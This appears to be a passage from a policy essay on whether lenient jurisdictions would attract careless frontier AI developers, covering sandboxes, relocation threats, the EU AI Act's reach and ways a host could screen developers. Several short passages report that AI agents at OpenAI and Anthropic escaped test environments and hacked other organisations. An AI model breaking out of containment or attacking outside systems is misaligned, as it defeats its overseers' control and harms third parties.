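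The draft law may also have been a way to obtain advanced American chips, which the United States did not freely export, according to analysts cited by Computer Weekly. If the data centres counted as foreign territory, Washington might worry less about who controlled the chips. But in May 2025, while the law was still a draft, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 of them to a Saudi state-owned company.

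Saudi Arabia also attracted a big customer without the law. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, would develop a 500-megawatt data centre with the Saudi state-backed company Humain (Bloomberg, *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, 2025). By September 2026 the Saudi technology minister was in Silicon Valley promoting plans for more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, over 28 times as much (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026). That headline's list of what the kingdom now offers does not include lighter regulation.

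### Sandboxes and copyright exceptions

Many governments call themselves friendly to AI, but fewer have put specific measures into law. The table covers governments that have enacted or proposed such measures.

| Place | Legal offer | What a developer could gain | Lighter safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | No fines and one soft duty | Yes, compared with the EU |
| Saudi Arabia | Draft Global AI Hub Law, 2025 | Foreign law for hosted data | No |
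| United Arab Emirates | Decree-law on temporary licences, 2018 | Permission to test products that existing law doesn't cover | Possibly, case by case |
| Singapore | Copyright Act, 2021 | The right to copy works in order to train models | No |
| Britain | AI Growth Lab, proposed in October 2025 | Relaxed rules during supervised trials | Possibly, for particular uses |
| Utah | Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, 2024 | Negotiated relief from state rules and penalties | Yes, for particular products |
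| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, 2025 | Up to 36 months of testing with some state rules waived | Yes, but not from the act's own bans |
| Montana | Right to Compute Act, 2025 | A legal limit on future restrictions on computing | It makes strict rules harder to adopt |

The offers from the Emirates, Britain, Utah and Texas are versions of the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. One company that accepted Utah's offer was Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions. Ordinary medical rules would have been an obstacle to it.

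A sandbox benefits a company only by suspending rules the company would otherwise have to follow. No ordinary Texas law governs how companies train frontier models, so a waiver there saves a frontier developer very little (C in the moving rule is close to zero). The Texas sandbox also requires participants to describe their product's risks and report on the tests every quarter, which is more than Arizona required of Uber.

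Montana's law comes closer to offering frontier developers light-touch regulation. It lets the state restrict the private use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest, which would make a future cap on training harder to defend in court. But a later legislature could repeal the law, and no frontier developer appears to have moved to Montana because of it.

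Singapore's copyright exception lets companies copy works for computer analysis, even for profit, if they have lawful access to them, and contracts cannot override it. Japan has had its own broad exception since 2019. These laws can save developers a lot in licence fees and legal costs. Authors may object to the copying, but it does not show that a developer is careless about safety.

The United Arab Emirates mainly offers developers energy and chips. OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The project depends on American permission to export the chips, so the US government has a say over it even though the Emirates lacks AI rules of its own.

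### Britain and Austria court Anthropic

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, received two unusual invitations in 2026. Both followed disputes with its own government.

Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the American defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", which limits how other military suppliers can work with it. The British government saw an opportunity to attract the company, and officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a stock listing in both countries, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, which summarises a Financial Times report. National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* reports that the prime minister's office backed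 the plans and that officials expected to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May.

In mid-April, Anthropic announced a London office with space for 800 people, up from the 200 or so it employed there. Shehadi (2026), in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, quotes a company executive who praised Britain's AI talent and its "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety". One of these, the government's AI Security Institute, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher at the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi that the Pentagon dispute might have sped up the expansion, but that it could well have happened within a few years anyway.

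The dual listing has not happened. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that a person familiar with the talks considered it "aspirational and unlikely". In June Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in the United States (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*). The dispute that prompted Britain's approach also became less pressing in August, when a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026).

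The second invitation came from Austria. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States, according to *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026).

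The European Commission reacted before Austria did, warning that US export controls should not discriminate, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk, according to APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

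Two weeks later Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen suggesting that the EU explore hosting Anthropic. He offered legal certainty, access to the European market, capital and suitable values. He did not explain how the EU could do this and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment, and no move followed.

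Pröll could not have offered lighter safety rules, because the EU's AI Act applies in Austria. A European headquarters probably would not have solved the problem either. The models were in the United States, and the US government, which had just barred foreigners from using them, was unlikely to let the company move them to Vienna.

Britain and Austria were both courting Anthropic because it had fallen out with its government. In the British case, the quarrel was over restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep. One company's experience doesn't show what developers in general want, but it does show that a developer can have reasons to look abroad that are unrelated to avoiding safety rules, just as Arizona's dust storms attracted Google.

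### Threats to leave, and one company that left

No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or its main training work to escape safety rules. Several have hinted that they might leave, or that others would.

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in several EU countries.

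Opponents of California's SB 1047 gave similar warnings in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and OpenAI wrote that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The main developers stayed in California.

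OpenAI's other dispute with California was over its corporate structure. The company was founded as a charity, and the state's attorney general had to decide whether to oppose its plan to give investors a larger stake. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state if the plan failed. OpenAI denied planning to leave. In October the attorney general let the restructuring go ahead after winning safety concessions and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, which suggests that the state took the possibility of a move seriously.

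These episodes resemble the threats by banks that Ringe considered mostly empty. A threat is easy to make and may soften the rules, so it is poor evidence of what a developer would do. Developers have been more willing to withhold products, which doesn't require moving staff. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

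Developers often cancel projects for more mundane reasons. OpenAI withdrew from a large data centre in north-eastern England in April 2026 because of energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law, according to Shehadi. In the same week it signalled that it would more than double its British workforce, so energy costs can evidently deter a company from building data centres in a country where it still wants to hire engineers.

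Manus, a start-up founded in China, did move its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, and it dismissed most of its Beijing staff, citing efficiency. It also had strong reasons to look less Chinese, because the US Treasury had been asking about an American firm's investment in it, and Anthropic, whose models it used, does not serve China. Manus is not a frontier developer, though, since its AI agent runs largely on other companies' models.

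Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Although Manus had moved from China to Singapore, China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale within days. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it. Manus seems to have moved for access to American money and technology, so its case is about geopolitics rather than a careless firm seeking lenient safety rules.

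### Governments that try to keep AI work at home

The US government, like China's, wants to keep AI work at home. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", arguing that China would otherwise take them all (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

It is unclear what Trump meant to do. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he said both that companies could still build abroad if they paid the tax and that his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland. He gave no rate or starting date and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress.

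The idea is also somewhat at odds with a programme he had ordered in July 2025 to help American companies export complete AI systems, including the hardware. Two senators responded to that programme by asking for rules that would encourage companies to keep most of the computing used to train frontier models in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Lawmakers Call for Robust Export Controls in AI Regulations*.

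Export controls on the best chips already give the United States a more practical tool than a tax. Draft rules from March 2026 would have required foreign buyers ordering at least 200,000 advanced chips to invest in American data centres and possibly accept on-site inspections. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes an earlier deal on similar terms, in which the Emirates had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on their own projects.

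In the moving rule, all these measures raise M, the cost of moving. Their stated purpose is to stay ahead of China, and they apply equally to a developer that moves to avoid safety rules and one that moves for cheap electricity. But they make moving much harder for a frontier AI developer than for an online gambling operator, which could leave Curaçao for Anjouan by filling in some forms. A developer that wanted to train its models in a lenient country would need chips that the United States can refuse to send there.

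## Whether a light-touch offer would mainly attract developers avoiding safety scrutiny

A government that offered frontier AI developers only lighter safety rules would probably attract very few of them. The biggest developers depend on American chips and data centres, and the EU's rules apply to whatever they sell in Europe, wherever they are based. The offer would be worth most to developers the EU's rules hardly reach because they either use powerful models internally without selling them or publish models for anyone to download. It's harder to say whether those developers are careless.

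### What a developer would save and lose by moving

Under the moving rule from the theory section, a firm moves if C − R + T is greater than M. Every term is uncertain for a frontier developer.

C is the compliance cost the developer would escape. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act costs as much as €400,000 for some AI systems, and another that it adds as much as 17% to development costs. Neither estimate is specific to frontier models. For a hypothetical model that costs €1 billion to develop, C would be at most €400,000 by the first estimate and €170 million by the second.

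How much a developer would save by moving depends on the safety work it would have done anyway. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, with a safety chapter that covers only the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must write a safety framework before releasing a model, test the model with methods such as simulated attacks, and decide whether the risks are acceptable before going further. A developer that already does this would avoid little more than paperwork by moving.

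Delay could cost a developer more than the compliance work itself. If a new model would earn an extra $300 million a month, a two-month delay for compulsory testing would cost $600 million. But a careful developer would have spent some of that time testing anyway, so again the careless one has more to gain from looser rules.

R is the value of a strict regulator's approval. No Western government licenses the training of frontier models, so the closest equivalent to a strict licence is signing the EU's code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. They can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

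Customers and investors will pay for care that protects them, such as keeping a bank's data private, but they have less reason to pay for care that protects strangers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers, not the companies that use the same model for office work. R is therefore probably small for the risks that worry governments most, unless victims can sue the developer.

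In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a way to raise R. Developers could volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete for a handful of clients. This arrangement is uncomfortably similar to Curaçao's master licences, though the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

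T covers the electricity, chips and money that governments already offer.

M is very high for a whole company. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power for frontier AI, according to Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, and American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud computing. A developer that moved its headquarters to Europe would still depend on American suppliers, which Washington could pressure, and would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate.

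A developer doesn't have to move everything, though. It can keep its offices in San Francisco and rent a data centre abroad. To use invented figures, suppose that escaping strict rules would save a careful developer $100 million and a careless one $1 billion, and that each would lose good standing with its regulator, worth $200 million, by moving. If moving the whole company costs $5 billion, both stay. If moving one training programme costs $500 million, only the careless developer moves it, because the savings must exceed the $700 million total loss. If the host also gives each developer a $700 million subsidy, both move the programme. A host is therefore most likely to attract mainly careless developers when the activity is cheap to move and light rules are all it offers.

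### One move at a time

There are too few developers for averages to mean much. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades nine companies and fails three.

Suppose that those three are the careless ones, and that each has a 15% chance of accepting a light-touch offer, against 5% for each of the other six. Careless developers would then make up most of the expected arrivals, but there is a 45% chance that nobody moves. If exactly one developer moves, there is a 37% chance that it is a careful one.

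We could therefore learn very little from a single arrival about whom such offers generally attract. One arrival could still matter a great deal, as Garantex did in Estonia, because the developer might train some of the world's most capable models. A host government would need to know about that particular company rather than the average applicant.

### Can outsiders tell the careful developers apart?

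Two public indicators of a developer's care are whether it signed the EU's code and the score, from 0 to 4.3, that the Future of Life Institute gave it in July 2026.

| Developer | EU code of practice | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full (as Google) | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Not signed | D+ | 1.32 |
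| Z.ai | Not signed | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed in full | F | 0.33 |

The four full signatories average 1.82, and the four companies that signed nothing average 0.89. But Mistral, a French company that signed everything, came last. xAI, which signed the safety chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright, also failed. Meta refused to sign and came fourth.

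Signing the code adds little burden, since the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. A refusal is also hard to interpret. In a statement quoted by Mondaq, Meta's head of global affairs complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta later signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. So it doesn't object to every code, although labelling content is a much smaller commitment than managing catastrophic risks.

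The two measures also overlap, because signing the code is one of the index's 37 indicators. The effect should be small, since the code is one of ten indicators in one of six categories. It would count for a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers weighted the categories equally, and the indicators within each category equally.

A bigger problem is that the index partly measures openness. Seven experts graded the companies, mostly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, and all three companies with failing grades are among them. Some may be more careful than their grades suggest, but a company that won't describe its precautions gives a host government no reason to assume it has any.

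The index can also rate companies too highly. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it misses incidents that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top-ranked companies, and hacked other organisations. But both companies disclosed what had happened, and a less open developer might have had a similar accident and kept quiet.

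Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests models directly instead of relying on what developers disclose. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when the user tries common tricks. The index treats every developer alike, but it doesn't measure how well a company guards models it has not released.

Together these sources separate the top of the field from the bottom fairly well, but they don't show whether Anthropic is more careful than Google DeepMind, or why the companies rank as they do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wondered whether the top three did well because they are American or because they are the richest and most experienced, and declined to guess (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). A host that attracted one of the failing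 companies would have had warning, so this would not be adverse selection in the strict sense; the host might know about the poor rating and not mind, as in Curaçao.

### Rules that follow the market

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Britain's gambling licence works in much the same way. A developer that left California for a lenient country would still have to follow the EU's rules unless it also gave up its European customers.

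The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The agents' escapes were the first test of these powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. In October it formally requested information. It asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

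The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both developers are based in San Francisco, so the EU has shown that it will question companies far outside its borders, though not yet that it can punish them.

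### Before a model goes on sale

The act is much less clear about what developers do with a model before they sell it. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. This gap is smaller than it seems for models that developers eventually sell in Europe. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks covers such a model's whole life, including its development.

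The larger gap concerns models that a developer keeps for itself. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a more powerful model private permanently, for example to design its successors. Pistillo, of the safety research group Apollo Research, argues that the act applies once a developer starts using a system internally. The argument relies partly on the act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".

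Because of those last three words, the definition could cover internal use in Paris but not in Riyadh. According to Apollo Research, the act might also apply to a foreign developer if its staff in the EU use the internal system's output. A company could avoid this by keeping that output away from its European offices.

The act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Lawyers doubt that the act covers the agents' escapes, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the AI Act offers no remedy when a model under test attacks a European company, although ordinary hacking laws might.

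California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A developer that wanted to escape scrutiny of its internal models would therefore have more reason to leave California than to avoid Europe. It could keep its headquarters in the state and move only the computers and the people who work with those models. Waymo did something similar with its most adventurous tests in Arizona. A lenient host could matter most for this kind of work.

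### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them, which lets anyone run the model on their own computers and change it. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them, and Ball notes that malicious users can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power.

The AI Act exempts openly released models from some paperwork but not from the safety duties that apply to the most advanced ones. Those duties are hard to enforce. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that developers declare their own compliance, regulators cannot verify it, and offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the rules.

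If a developer in a lenient country releases the weights of a dangerous model for free and sells nothing in Europe, a fine would be hard to collect. Banning sales would achieve nothing, because Europeans could still download the model. Rules based on the customer's location are also hard to enforce against unlicensed casinos, but regulators can at least ask banks to block payments to a casino, whereas free downloads involve no payments.

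### Who might come

The leading laboratories have the most to lose by moving because they need enormous computing power and want European customers. They are unlikely to relocate for lighter rules, but they could place some projects in a lenient country, especially those they never intend to sell.

Smaller developers could move more easily, but most have little to escape, because the code's safety chapter and California's law are both aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. The exception is a new company with enough money to train such a model from the start. Before it has hired researchers or signed contracts for computing power, its M is close to zero, so a light-touch offer may influence where founders start a company more than where existing companies go. Such a company would also have no safety record, so a host could judge only the founders' conduct in previous jobs. Some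 start-ups would still prefer strict rules because, like the weaker applicants in Lerner and Tirole's model, they lack a reputation and need someone else to vouch for them.

Developers that publish their models' weights have the weakest ties to the European market and would gain the most from a host that let them release untested models. That doesn't make them careless, since outside researchers can study and improve open models. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of releasing the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change. In the 2026 ranking, Chinese open-weight developers and Mistral are near the bottom, but so is xAI, which Krishan describes as a closed laboratory. Chinese developers may also have trouble leaving China, as the government's order to undo the sale of Manus suggests.

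Other developers might come to escape political pressure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier companies complained in June 2026 that the Trump administration's improvised controls did more damage than anything its predecessor had proposed. They were asking for formal rules, which a promise of few rules would not give them.

Political pressure can be hard to separate from safety scrutiny. The US government asked Anthropic to restrict two models that month because of concerns about their hacking abilities, and it asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 to a limited group first so it could assess the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A developer that moved because of such requests might be avoiding either arbitrary government or a sensible precaution, and it would give the same explanation in both cases.

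### Do light rules attract good developers?

Defenders of light rules argue, with some justification, that strict ones are often badly designed and that good developers leave because of the waste. If even specialists can't agree whether the AI Act covers internal testing, an honest developer may spend a lot on lawyers without making anyone safer. In July 2025, more than 40 of Europe's largest companies asked the Commission to delay the act. Unchecked paperwork can even drive out the careful firms first, as in the theory section's example.

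The industry goes further in its warnings about regulatory arbitrage. It argues that if one country imposes strict rules, developers will work somewhere with weaker ones, and the strict country will lose both the industry and its influence over safety. OpenAI made a mild version of this argument in its letter against SB 1047. In 2025, American supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a more dramatic one, warning that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China.

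Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The claim about investment is doubtful for AI. Private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU, according to Toma, although America's computing power and venture capital could explain the gap even if its lighter rules had no effect. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation also concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, so it may be a poor guide to how testing requirements would affect AI laboratories.

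Abiri argues more persuasively that any lead a country gained by dropping its safety rules might not last long, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But rapid catching up also means that more companies will be able to build dangerous models, including some with fewer ties to the United States, so more companies might accept a lenient country's offer.

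No frontier developer is known to have moved to escape safety rules, so the record so far does not support the simple warning that a light-touch offer would mainly attract developers avoiding scrutiny. Yew and colleagues describe cheaper ways to avoid the rules while staying within the letter of the law. For example, a company could have a person approve everything an AI system suggests and then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough for the AI Act to cover it. They found little documentation of such tactics in response to the act, which was still new. If developers can avoid the rules this way, few will move.

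### Which safeguards would carry over

Rules that apply based on where the customer is carry over best to AI models that developers sell, as the AI Act already shows. They do much less about models that developers use internally or release as free downloads, and in those cases someone has to supervise the developer itself.

After BCCI, regulators adopted supervision of whole banking groups, an approach that would also work well for overseeing AI developers. A developer could have its company in one country, its researchers in another and its computers in a third, with no government seeing all its work. Ball recommends regulating companies instead of individual models, so that one regulator would cover everything a company develops, including models for internal use. That regulator would need the cooperation of the countries where the data centres are.

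An approach like port inspection would only partly work for AI. A regulator can test a model sold in its country, much as a port inspector can board a ship and find a faulty lifeboat. But the test won't reveal what the developer is doing with a more powerful model abroad.

A substance requirement, which obliges a company to have real offices and staff in the jurisdiction, would be useless for screening developers, because any company able to train a frontier model can afford them. It would still give the host some leverage after a developer arrived, because the developer could not move a large data centre quickly, and officials could inspect it or cut off its power.

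AI regulation has no close counterpart to the rule that protected FTX's customers in Japan, which required customers' money to be kept separate from the firm's own. The nearest AI rule might require a developer to get an outside party's consent before connecting a dangerous model to the internet. The money rule is much easier to enforce because an accountant can count money, whereas testers may not find everything a model can do.

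Selective licensing is practical with so few applicants, but it works only if the host has something to lose. By the same arithmetic as for Gibraltar, a host that expected to gain $500 million from a developer and lose $5 billion in a disaster would tolerate a 10% chance of the disaster. It would tolerate a higher chance if most of the victims lived abroad.

No international body can grey-list countries that supervise AI developers poorly, as the Financial Action Task Force does with countries that have weak controls on money laundering. The United States could impose a harsher penalty by refusing to export chips to countries that don't supervise their developers.

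### How a host could screen developers

A host government can demand information that the public rankings lack. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish the details. A host could require those details, along with records of past accidents and the results of outside tests. It could also ask other governments what they had asked the developer to fix.

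One check at the start would not be enough, because companies' rankings change. Between the last two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies also change their own rules. The lead researcher on the index told Krishan that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain danger thresholds, but under its newer policy will consider a pause only if competitors do the same. A host that relied on such a promise would need to make it a condition of the licence.

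A regulatory sandbox in which the host can suspend rules helps it screen developers, because applicants must name the rules they want suspended. A developer that asks for relief from duplicate reporting is easier to trust than one that asks to skip outside testing.

National authorities that run sandboxes under the EU AI Act cannot relax the act's rules, and a company that completes a trial gets no presumption that its product complies (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). The sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies, especially small ones, prepare high-risk systems such as software that filters job applicants. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage" if national authorities interpret the act differently, because companies could choose the most convenient authority. There is little research on whether sandboxes work. Studies have found that financial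 technology attracted more venture capital where governments introduced sandboxes, but this doesn't show whether the companies were careful.

A host could attract careful developers by dropping paperwork and adding inspections. Suppose a strict country's reports cost every developer $50 million, and the host replaces them with thorough inspections. A careful developer would spend $10 million to pass these, and a careless one $300 million. Before moving expenses, the careful developer would save $40 million by relocating, while the careless one would lose $250 million. The offer would therefore attract careful developers if moving cost them less than $40 million, and their overall regulatory burden could still be lighter.

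A sandbox keeps risks low by keeping the test small, which works less well for frontier models than for most products, even in a well-run trial. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for a few hundred patients before it treats thousands, but a model that can break into computer systems has that ability from the first day. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing, so a host would need to check the test environment before letting a developer start.
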